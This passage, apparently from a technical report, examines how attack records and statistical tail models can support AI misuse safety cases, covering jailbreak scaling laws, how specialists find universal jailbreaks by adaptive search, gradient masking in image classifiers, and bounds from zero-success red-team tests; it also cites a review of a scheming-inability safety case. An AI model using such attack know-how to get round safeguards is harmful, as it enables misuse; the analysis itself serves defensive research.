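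Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the failure rate has no fixed exponent to estimate. In Biroli's model, p is the probability that a single attempt at a request succeeds, and −ln p is normally distributed across requests with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so p is lognormal (with a cap at 1). The failure rate after N attempts is then approximately the average of exp(−Np) across requests. Plotted against N on logarithmic axes, this rate falls more steeply as N grows, and for very large N the local exponent is about (ln N − μ)/σ².

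Biroli fitted the lognormal model to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, but tested the extrapolation from 100 to 10,000 tries on only two of them, both Qwen2.5 models, with 400 requests each. The lognormal forecasts of the failure rate were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average for both models, while the Beta forecasts were off by factors of 1.6 and 1.9. With stricter judging, the lognormal errors shrank to between 4% and 7%, and the Beta errors ranged from 25% to about 70%.

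These forecasts used much more data than SABER's. Biroli sampled 300 answers on each of the 100 tries, or 30,000 answers per request, whereas Feng and colleagues used 100 per request. Answers from the same try resemble one another, so 30,000 of them provide less information than 30,000 independent tries, but they still reveal much smaller success probabilities than 100 answers can. Biroli fitted both curves to results from the same tries, which makes the comparison between them useful, but it does not show that a developer with 100 answers per request could forecast 10,000 tries to within 20%.

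The best evidence against a fixed exponent comes from the larger Qwen model. With the stricter of two judges, its local exponent rose from 0.24 at 100 tries to 0.37 at 300, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. With a Beta distribution, the exponent also rises at first, roughly as a·N/(N + b), but it should nearly stop rising once N is much larger than b. Feng and colleagues fitted values of b that were all below 17, so the exponent for a Beta like theirs would barely change after 300 tries. A rising exponent would also explain why most of SABER's forecasts were too low. Still, two related models are a small sample, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

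### When success seems to grow exponentially

In some experiments, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially instead of as a power law. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, attribute this to the strength of the attack. A weak attack leaves some requests with success probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, while a strong one raises even the hardest requests above some minimum probability, so that the failure rate falls roughly as N^(−ν)·e^(−μN). The exponent ν corresponds to a, and μ, which is not Biroli's mean, increases with that minimum.

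Biroli's explanation is that the test set is finite. Any finite set has a hardest request, with some success probability p_min. Once the number of attempts N is well above 1/p_min, that request accounts for most of the remaining failures, so the overall failure rate falls exponentially, as it does for any single request, even if the wider population of requests follows a lognormal or a power law.

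The two explanations predict different results when a researcher adds requests. If the attack has raised every request's chance of success above some minimum, the exponential phase should begin at about the same N in a larger set. If the phase appears only because the set is finite, it should begin later, because a larger set will usually contain a harder request. Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the phase began later in larger subsets. This supports the finite-set explanation for these data, but Halder and colleagues studied other models and attacks, where a minimum could still exist. A developer who sees an exponential phase should therefore repeat the test with more requests before extending the curve to requests outside the set.

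Judging errors can produce the same pattern, because over thousands of tries even a rare error will make an impossible request count as answered. Biroli's main judge had this problem. In a check by hand, only 14% of the answers it had flagged on the smaller Qwen model were harmful. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of 97 answers that it alone had flagged were harmful, so the apparent minimum there came almost entirely from judging errors. For the second judge, 79% of flagged answers were harmful, so the results with stricter judging deserve more weight.

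*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar problem in a test that repeated unchanged requests. The measured success rate was 100% when a program only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model evaluated the answers, and 42% in the researchers' own informal review. For large N, the developer should check by hand at least the first apparent success on each hard request.

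### Why the lognormal is now the pessimistic choice

For a developer, the lognormal is a more pessimistic curve for repeated attempts than the power law. Its lower tail is thinner, so it leaves fewer requests that the model almost never answers, and repeated attempts succeed sooner. The power law is more pessimistic about the sizes of attacks, because its thicker upper tail puts more attackers at very high scores.

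The table compares the two in the worked example. The lognormal has a median success probability of 1.3% per try and a log-standard deviation of 3, which gives the same 60% success rate after 100 tries and about the same slope at that point.

| Tries per request | Unanswered under the Beta model | Unanswered under the lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 4.5% |
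| 1 million | 2.5% | 0.08% |

The success rate after 10,000 tries is about 90% under the Beta model and 95% under the lognormal. The gap comes from requests that the AI model answers less than once in 100,000 tries, which make up about 6% of all requests under the Beta model and 0.8% under the lognormal. If a developer's argument relies on some requests staying unanswered, the lognormal is the safer of the two assumptions, though neither is a worst case.

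The difference matters less if safeguards keep N small. In the example, banning attackers after 100 tries per request would hold the success rate at 60% under either model. The limit would have to apply to all of an attacker's accounts combined.

### Data that could separate the two models

Testing more requests 100 times each would not settle the question. Singh and Singh proved that n tries per request generally cannot determine the failure rate beyond n tries, however many requests the developer tests. In their two sets of results on competition maths problems, 16 tries per problem left a range of possible failure rates after 1,000 tries. The highest and lowest rates differed by a factor of 183 in one set and 2,612 in the other. With 64 tries, they differed by about 3%. These ranges leave out sampling noise, and going from 100 tries to 10,000 is a longer extrapolation than going from 16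 or 64 to 1,000.

The most useful data therefore come from more tries on the hardest requests. Kazdan and colleagues recommend always choosing the request with the fewest successes so far and, among ties, the one with the fewest tries. If the worked example had 400 requests, 160 would be unanswered after 100 tries, and the developer could continue with only those. After 10,000 tries, about 40 would remain unanswered under the Beta model and about 18 under the lognormal. Either number would typically vary by four or five by chance.

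One count is not enough, because a Beta distribution with an a of 0.47 would also leave about 18 unanswered. The developer has to check whether the exponent keeps rising. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives a test for this. The developer divides the number of unanswered requests by the number that are first answered on the next try, and plots the ratio against the number of tries so far. The average numbers give a straight line with slope 1/a under the Beta model, and a line that bends downwards under the lognormal. In the example, the ratio after 10,000 tries would be about 33,000 under the Beta model and 15,000 under the lognormal. With a few hundred requests, the developer would have to pool many tries to see the difference.

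Some requests will probably never draw a harmful answer, however many attempts are made. Under the strictest judging, up to 43 of Biroli's 400 requests drew none in 10,000 attempts. Success on such a request could be impossible or just have a probability well below one in 10,000, and the data cannot show which.

A smooth curve can also miss a single outlier. Singh and Singh examined 127 school maths problems. The success rate was above 20% on 126 of them and 0.13% on the other. With one method of estimating the true rates, the Beta forecast understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. For harmful requests, an error in this direction would exaggerate the risk, but also hide which request the safeguards block most reliably.

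Both models apply only to attackers who do not learn. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attempts that depend on earlier ones, and Biroli excludes attacks that improve step by step. The 2019 study *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* models people who reuse the best parts of earlier attempts, and predicts shorter runs of failure than chance alone would produce. Even slow learning can greatly reduce the number of tries needed. A request with a success probability of one in 1,000 takes about 690 independent tries for a 50% chance of an answer. If each failure raised that probability by 1% of its current value, about 210 tries would be enough.

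## Asking whether capable attackers belong to the observed population

Every forecast from attack records assumes that the strongest future attacks will come from the same distribution as the weak ones, which may be false for attacks by a government hacking team. An analyst who fit a tail perfectly to the speeds of 100,000 cyclists still couldn't use the fit to estimate a motorcycle's speed. If hobbyists and petty criminals make most of the attacks in a log, their scores may be just as unhelpful for predicting what a team with specialists, money and private tools could do.

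Attackers' skill may instead vary continuously, with no gap between amateurs and experts. Amateurs turn professional, tools spread, and the best hobbyists may be about as good as the weakest state teams. If skill is continuous, experts are further along the same distribution, and records from skilled testers would show the developer more of its tail. A record that contains only weak attackers is consistent with either possibility, so deciding between them requires other evidence.

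### A group too rare to appear in the record

Suppose that one account in 200,000 belongs to an expert. The chance that a record of 100,000 accounts contains no expert is

(1 − 1/200,000)^100,000 ≈ 61%

Ten million future accounts would contain about 50 of these experts. They are a *hidden component*, a group too rare to appear in the sample but expected in the full deployment. When the sample contains none of them, the fitted tail is the same whether or not they exist, as with the missing inputs behind the occupancy term.

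The table applies this to the invented record, whose fitted power law has a tail exponent of 2. It assumes that all 50 experts would score above 1,000 and half of them above 10,000.

| Attack score | Forecast accounts above it, per ten million | Actual number with 50 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 25 |

The forecast is six times too low at 1,000 and about 250 times too low at 10,000.

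Finding no experts in the record is also weak evidence that there are none. If a developer initially thought there was a 50% chance that such a group existed, finding no experts among 100,000 accounts would lower that probability only to 38%. If the detector notices just half of the experts, the chance of finding none when the group does exist rises to 78%, and the probability that the group exists falls only to 44%.

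The developer would need about 600,000 accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one expert, and one may not be enough to change the forecast. If the invented record also contained an expert with a score of 2,000, the Hill estimate of the tail exponent above a threshold of 10 would move from 2.00 to 1.98, because 1,000 ordinary scores would outweigh it. The one-in-a-million level would rise by about 5%. With a threshold of 100, which leaves only ten ordinary accounts, the exponent would fall to about 1.4. An analyst might then want to remove the expert's score as an outlier, although it would be the only observation from the most important group.

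### Evidence on whether skill is continuous

If skill is continuous, attackers should appear at every level between ordinary users and experts, and experts should mostly be better at what others already do. Signs of a separate population would be a gap in the scores, methods that no ordinary attacker uses, or success against models that ordinary attackers always fail to break.

The clearest comparison comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled attacks from a pool of 67 building blocks, choosing the blocks at random for one set of attacks and with expert guidance for another. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

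| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expert guidance raised the success rate about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. But across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the experts' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 with those of random search, so both tended to do best on the same combinations. Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts made attacks on known weak points more effective and did not find different ones.

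This supports the continuous view, but the design of the test favours that result. The experts had to use the same building blocks as the random search, so they could not try an entirely new method. The test also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses.

The two rows of zeros are harder to interpret. No successes in 1,000 random attacks is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.3%. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 could be universal jailbreaks if the random search sampled all combinations evenly.

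Neither search found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, but specialists have. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, developed one for malicious cyber requests in six hours. OpenAI updated the safeguards afterwards, so the two teams may have attacked different versions.

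The pattern is similar for GPT-5.6. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

Because of these results, a safety case also should not use the price of a random search as a minimum cost for experts. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either of the two strongest models, if one exists. A few hours of a specialist's time would normally cost far less, and FAR.AI acknowledges that its estimate describes a low-effort attacker.

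One report on government testing supports the idea that weak and strong attacks are continuous. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes an automated system, built by the government testers, that started from a fairly weak jailbreak and improved it step by step until it was universal. Strong attacks can therefore be developed from weak ones, but most people who use weak attacks have no such system and may not be able to do the same.

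A developer can run its own check by comparing the fitted tail with the number of skilled people it can find. The power law for the invented record puts about 2.5 accounts per ten million above a score of 2,000. If the developer can recruit 30 people who reach that score under realistic conditions, either the fitted tail is too thin or people with that much skill rarely attack the service. The developer cannot determine which from the test scores. It also cannot add the recruits' scores to the record, because nobody knows how many future accounts each recruit represents.

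### How long experts need

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The specialists took 10 minutes on the earlier model, because a publicly known attack still worked, and more than seven hours on the later one, which required a new attack. Davies gives further comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AISI team's work.

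| Comparison | Faster case | Slower case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological requests | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | AISI |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological ones | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | Davies |
| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | Davies |

By the time of its report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Seven hours is a large improvement on 10 minutes, but it is only one working day for a specialist.

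The gap between experts and ordinary users is harder to measure. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but gives no measured time. The nearest comparison is with the outside testers whom Sharma and colleagues recruited. They spent about 4,720 hours, nearly 700 times as long, without finding a universal jailbreak. That ratio probably exaggerates the difference in skill, because the testers faced an unusually strict prototype.

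AISI's specialists also had help that no outside attacker would get. For one set of tests on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, internal policy documents and access to the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so they could test others separately. An equally skilled outsider might need much longer than the published times, which also leave out the two years the team had already spent learning to break models.

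Even so, the jump from 10 minutes to seven hours suggests how a safeguard can turn gradual differences in skill into a large gap in attack scores, so that a separate group appears. While a public jailbreak works, anyone who can copy it succeeds. Once the developer blocks it, people who rely on copying score zero, while those who can invent a new attack are delayed by a day. A developer with strong safeguards should therefore trust a smooth extrapolation less than one with weak safeguards, because most people in its record will be unable to succeed at all.

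Skill at jailbreaking is also only part of what makes an attacker dangerous. In a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic separates expertise in hacking from expertise in using language models, and notes that a jailbreak can rate highly on one and poorly on the other. A hacking team with a borrowed jailbreak could do more harm than the best jailbreaker in the record and still have an unremarkable attack score.

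Capable groups already misuse these models. Timm and colleagues cite cases of lone actors planning shootings and bombings, terrorist groups seeking help with combat and daily operations, and states carrying out cyberattacks. Guru and colleagues scored a set of banned accounts, and the espionage group among them stood out for the software it had built around the model. This group looks more like a different kind of attacker than a larger draw from the same distribution, although it is a single case.

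### Searching instead of sampling

Extreme value theory treats observations as random draws, but capable attackers use the results of earlier tries to choose the next one. Suppose an attack has six settings with ten options each, and only one of the million combinations works. An attacker who tries combinations at random needs about a million tries on average. An attacker who learns after each try whether one setting is right can fix the settings one at a time and needs at most 60. The working combination is equally rare in both cases, so a correct estimate of its rarity would be little help in predicting how soon the second attacker will find it.

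Recent tests show how much this matters for well-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three AI judges checked every apparent success. Fixed disguises for a request hardly ever worked any more, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses. In February 2026, a post on AISI's *Blog* introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

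When an attacker searches for a working attack, the developer's log shows a run of related attempts that get closer to success over time. Random sampling would produce no such trend within an account. A tail fitted to data grouped by attacker reflects how much search helped the attackers in the log, but not how much it would help a more capable attacker who has not yet appeared.

### An earlier dispute in image recognition

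Researchers in image recognition argued over a similar problem in 2018. A tiny change to a photograph, often invisible to people, can make an image classifier choose the wrong label, and the researchers wanted to know how small that change could be. Running an attack gives only an upper limit, since a better attack might need a smaller change. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates a lower limit without running an attack.

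Let g be the classifier's score for the correct label minus its score for a wrong one. The attack succeeds once it changes the image enough to bring g down to zero. If g is 3 for the original image and can fall by at most 10 per unit of change, no change smaller than 0.3 can succeed. In general, a successful change must be at least g/L, where g is its value for the original image and L is the steepest slope of g anywhere near that image.

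Nobody can measure the slope everywhere, so Weng and colleagues measured it at random points near the image. They drew 500 batches of 1,024 points and kept the steepest slope from each. They fitted an extreme value distribution with a negative tail index to these 500 slopes and used its upper limit as their estimate of L.

For nearly all images, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject the distribution fitted to random samples. But some of the lower limits derived from that fit were wrong, because an attacker who searched could fool the classifier with a change smaller than the limit. For Inception-v3, the CLEVER score was larger than the change a strong attack needed for 15% to 25% of images, depending on which wrong label the attack aimed for. For two other large classifiers the figure was at most 4%, and with a weaker attack or another way of measuring the change, it was zero. Weng and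 colleagues add that the scores for Inception-v3 were too high by only a fairly small amount.

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructed a case in which CLEVER fails completely. Suppose a program rounds all pixel values before they reach a vulnerable classifier. The rounded values form a staircase, flat almost everywhere with sudden jumps. The random points CLEVER samples almost always land on the flat parts, where the slope is zero, so CLEVER rates the classifier as extremely robust. But an attacker can still cross a jump, so the classifier is about as easy to fool as before.

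The theory behind CLEVER does not allow sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. Narrowing the ramps can bring the chance that any sample lands on one as close to zero as desired. Computer rounding errors can have a similar effect by accident, and in either case the user sees a good score and no warning.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is meant for designers who know how their network processes an image. A designer who knows about the rounding step can measure slopes as if that step were absent. They tested this on a 121-layer classifier with two transformations, rounding and image compression. Average scores were 19% to 28% lower than without the transformations, so neither made the classifier look falsely robust.

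The reply addresses the staircase example but not the broader objection. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knew about the staircase could remove it, and worried more about failures that nobody notices. Such failures were common at the time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that seven of nine defences from a leading machine learning conference relied on a related effect, which made attacks fail without making the classifier secure.

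In attack records, ordinary accounts correspond to the random points and experts to the narrow ramps. Knowing the mechanism solved the problem for CLEVER, and a developer can apply the same remedy by recruiting known kinds of expert and measuring them separately. Adding more ordinary accounts would find experts slowly. Neither approach covers a kind of expert the developer has never thought of.

### Changes after the record ends

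A fitted tail can also become outdated because attackers and safeguards respond to each other. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, counted the known jailbreaks that worked on three successive Claude models and found 130 for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The last count is a minimum because testing stopped when Anthropic suspended access to the model. Such counts depend on what qualifies as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic disputed another alleged jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8.

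A drop of this size leaves the developer with much less data. If the number of accounts above 10 in the invented record fell in the same proportion, from 1,000 to 85, the standard error of the tail exponent would rise from 0.06 to 0.22. The drop is also better evidence about old attacks than about new ones. Davies reports that whenever defenders made progress, the AISI team developed more sophisticated attacks in response. In a log, this appears as a sharp fall in scores after an update, followed by a recovery as unfamiliar methods replace the old ones. A developer who fits the tail to the weeks between the fall and the recovery will underestimate future risk.

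If one expert makes a working method public, many others can copy it within days. If each of the 50 experts in the example has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If 1,000 people then use the method, they will outnumber the experts 20 to one, and the share of accounts with expert results will rise above one in 200,000. The developer would see many accounts reach similar scores at about the same time with nearly identical inputs. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this risk by giving a jailbreak the full score for discoverability if it is public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work.

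Better AI tools raise everyone's ability more gradually. AISI's 2025 report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and a 2026 AISI blog post reported that the pace had increased. AISI also found that people without a scientific background who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group with only the internet. Attackers can increasingly get such help from models that no company can monitor or withdraw. In AISI's cyber tests, recent models with freely downloadable weights matched the best closed models from four to seven months earlier.

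Even modest growth in ability has a large effect on a tail. With a tail exponent of 2, doubling every attack score quadruples the number of accounts above any given high level. If scores doubled every eight months, the number above 1,000 would be 64 times as high after two years. Attack scores may grow much more slowly than the length of cyber tasks, but a forecast for next year has to assume some growth rate, and one month of data is almost useless for estimating it.

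If this drift is occurring, new accounts will score higher than new accounts did a few months earlier, both at ordinary levels and in the tail. Guru and colleagues found a rise in the share of riskier accounts, which could be an example. Jones and colleagues note that data from a small public trial before launch can reduce the difference between test inputs and real ones, but cannot account for changes over time.

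Strong attackers may also save a new jailbreak for an important target, because developers block the attacks they discover and each use risks exposing it. Until then, an expert's account may have a score of zero or one, which puts it among the 99,000 accounts that a tail fit above 10 excludes. The only trace might be a single successful attempt followed by inactivity, and many harmless accounts will look the same.

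## Writing a claim that a safety case can use

Attack records can support a safety case if each claim matches what the records cover. Claims about rare, capable attackers also need stated assumptions and other kinds of evidence.

### How a safety case joins claims to evidence

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build a safety case in six steps. The developer defines the system and the decision to be made, lists the outcomes it must avoid, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model. It then divides the system into parts, argues that no single part is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome, and argues the same for parts acting together. These arguments form a tree in which broad claims rest on narrower ones, down to evidence such as test results. A developer can also assign a probability to each claim and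 combine the probabilities into an estimate of the total risk.

The 2025 example of a misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues has such a tree. Its top claim is that an AI assistant does not raise the risk of one class of harm above a threshold, and three claims support it:

- The assistant can raise this risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- As long as the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk along that route stays below the threshold.
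- The safeguards stay in place and remain effective for the whole deployment.

Most of the paper is about how to show that safeguards slow novices down enough. In its example, the claim that only novices matter rests on one piece of evidence, an expert assessment of tests of the model's capabilities. If that assessment is wrong and a state hacking team could also benefit from the model, the top claim would be unsupported even if every test of the safeguards had gone well.

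*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes similar gaps in Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The argument did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose a definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The argument also applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

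The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the argument's underlying theory that severe harm requires the stealth of the most skilled humans. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. A reviewer could challenge the invented attack record in the same way, because an expert who needs only one answer can be dangerous with a score of 1.

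A safety case also needs a numerical threshold, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a rate of one in a million is low enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. The undated post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on biological misuse contain decent evidence about their safeguards, but not a full, valid safety case.

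### Where an estimate of attackers enters

Clymer and colleagues convert test results into risk with what they call an uplift model. It covers projects in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The expected harm per year is

a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of projects per year, D is the average damage from a successful project, f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that a project of length t succeeds. The uplift is this harm minus the harm that would occur without the assistant.

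Safeguards reduce the risk by making projects take longer. If a novice sends Q requests a day to an unprotected model, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the novice needs another E(r) days to get around them, so reaching the same chance of success takes r/Q + E(r) days.

In a made-up example, novices start 40 projects a year. Each project needs 100 answers and has a 10% chance of success once the novice has them. At five requests a day, an unprotected model provides the answers in 20 days, and safeguards add 60 days. If half of novices would persist for 20 days but only one in 20 would persist for 80, the safeguards cut the expected number of successful projects from 2 a year to 0.2.

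Attack records can inform two of these inputs. The number of attackers who keep trying for weeks helps to estimate a, and how fast they collect harmful answers helps to check the red team's estimate of E(r). The records contain little information about D, or about whether the answers would be enough for a project to succeed.

The result can be badly wrong if the model leaves out a group of attackers. Suppose experts also start two projects a year, each with a 30% chance of success. They would add 0.6 expected successes, three times as many as the 40 novice projects. A red team more competent than the average novice would not reveal the omission, because the missing projects come from experts.

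The uplift model also treats projects as independent, although one shared jailbreak could speed up many of them at once. Clymer and colleagues address this by simulating what happens after a universal jailbreak appears. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month does so before the threshold is passed. They warn that such an argument is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

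### Claims the records can and cannot support

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which requires a system to be safe "for a given application in a given environment". A claim based on attack records should therefore name the population, the period, and the versions of the model and safeguards. The table gives example sentences based on the invented record, in which ten of 100,000 accounts scored above 100 and the highest score was 290.

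| Support | Model sentence | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the data | Among 100,000 similar accounts in a similar month, with the same model and safeguards, 3 to 22 will obtain more than 100 detected harmful answers (95% interval). | The record contains ten such accounts. |
| Supported only under a stated assumption | If the tail fitted above a score of 10 keeps its shape and accounts are independent, one account in a million will on average score above about 880 (95% interval 490 to 1,600). | The forecast level is three times the highest observed score. |
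| Not supported | The highest score among the next million accounts will be at most 880. | This would be wrong about 63% of the time even if the fitted curve were exact. |
| Not supported | No attacker will obtain more than 1,000 harmful answers. | The record contains no information about kinds of attacker it lacks. |

The range of 3 to 22 allows for chance variation in both months' counts. The underlying rate could be between about 5 and 18 per 100,000, and next month's count will vary around it. Both ranges assume that accounts are independent.

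The interval for the return level also assumes independence. A developer that does not know how accounts are related should report the wider interval for clusters of five, about 230 to 3,300, or at least include both intervals in the claim.

A developer can sometimes support an upper limit with evidence about how the service works. For example, engineers can directly test whether the software closes every account after 60 detected harmful answers. If it does, the developer can claim that no account can obtain more than 60 such answers. This is much narrower than a claim about attackers, who can open new accounts or obtain answers that the detector misses.

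### When no tester succeeds

Suppose a developer recruits 400 people to attack its safeguards and all of them fail. If each had the same chance p of success and they worked independently, the chance of 400 failures would be (1 − p)^400, which is 5% when p is about 0.75%. A higher p would make 400 failures even less likely, so about 0.75% is the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate for testers of the same kind who put in the same effort.

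The limit is about 3/n when the number of testers n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The data are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.75%, or an expected 7.5 successes if 1,000 similar attackers appear in deployment. The actual number could be higher, since at that rate there is about an 8% chance that 12 or more would succeed. To lower the limit to 0.1 expected successes among 1,000 attackers, the developer would need about 30,000 testers who all failed.

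Effort matters as much as the number of people. If each tester worked for ten hours, the developer has 4,000 hours of testing without a success, which gives an upper limit of about one success per 1,300 hours. At that rate, an attacker who worked for 100 hours would have a 7% chance of success, so about 72 of 1,000 such attackers could succeed. This assumes a constant chance of success per hour. That chance probably rises as attackers learn about the system, which would make the true figure higher.

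The same arithmetic applies to Sharma and colleagues' programme, in which recruited testers found no universal jailbreak. With 183 active participants, the upper limit on the chance that any one person finds a universal jailbreak is about 1.6%. Based on the 4,720 hours they worked, the upper limit on the rate is about one per 1,600 hours. Neither limit applies to specialists such as those at AISI.

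When testers share methods, a result with no successes is weaker evidence, and so is a tail estimate. If the 400 testers worked in 80 teams of five and everyone in a team tried the same attacks, there would be only 80 independent tests. The upper limit on the success rate would rise to 3.7%, or 37 expected successes among 1,000 independent attackers.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied this problem for safety-critical software and found that a test record with no failures can justify less confidence than one with a few. If failures come in clusters, even unreliable software can run for a long time without failing, whereas a few isolated failures are evidence against clustering. They also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the software can eventually become less confident as it passes more tests.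 A developer should therefore report how its testers were related and what they tried, as well as how many failed.

### Can testing prove a very low failure rate?

Software engineers had a similar debate long before language models. Civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, and two papers from 1993 argued that testing could not show that software met such a standard.

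In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long the tests would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails about once in ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

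Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a long run without failures says about the future. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance of another 1,000 without one. If we count testers instead of hours, and 400 testers have all failed to break the model, the chance that the next 1,000 similar attackers will all fail too is 400/1,400, or 29%.

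They also considered evidence from how developers build software. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable products in n tries, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good products this is 86%, far too low for a safety-critical system. They concluded that combining this evidence with a long test helps, but not dramatically.

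Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. This is relevant to AI because a developer can run a fixed automated attack millions of times in parallel and show that it rarely works. But the developer cannot speed up tests with skilled people in the same way, or find thousands of experts to take part.

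The main reply to the 1993 papers is that engineers often know something before testing starts. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) calculates how far self-driving cars must travel without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. Classical statistics requires 275 million miles. If engineers are already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If they are only 10% confident, the cars need 476 million.

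These figures come from *conservative Bayesian inference*. The engineers state only the part of their prior belief that they can justify, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a target. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. When there are no failures, the resulting confidence that the rate is at most p is

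θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

where ε is the target rate, θ is the prior confidence that the system meets it, and n is the number of tests.

A developer could apply the formula to its testers. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that their success rate is at most 0.75%, and its target is 0.01%. If it is already 90% confident that the safeguards meet the target, about 100 testers would be enough, provided they all fail. If it is only 10% confident beforehand, it would need about 690, compared with 400 under the classical method.

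The saving is only as credible as the 90% confidence it depends on. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simple safety systems that engineers can verify separately, such as one that stops the car. A limit on the number of requests per verified identity might play a similar role for an AI service. The success of earlier classifiers is a much weaker reason for confidence in a new one, since attackers will look for inputs on which it fails. With this kind of prior, no amount of testing can support a claim that the failure rate is below the target.

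Developers can gather evidence gradually during deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer starts with limited use and expands it as safe operation accumulates. Starting small would also reduce the damage from an unexpected jailbreak. But a trial without incident is weaker evidence about expert attackers, who may wait for the full release, than about ordinary users.

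### Making the share of capable attackers explicit

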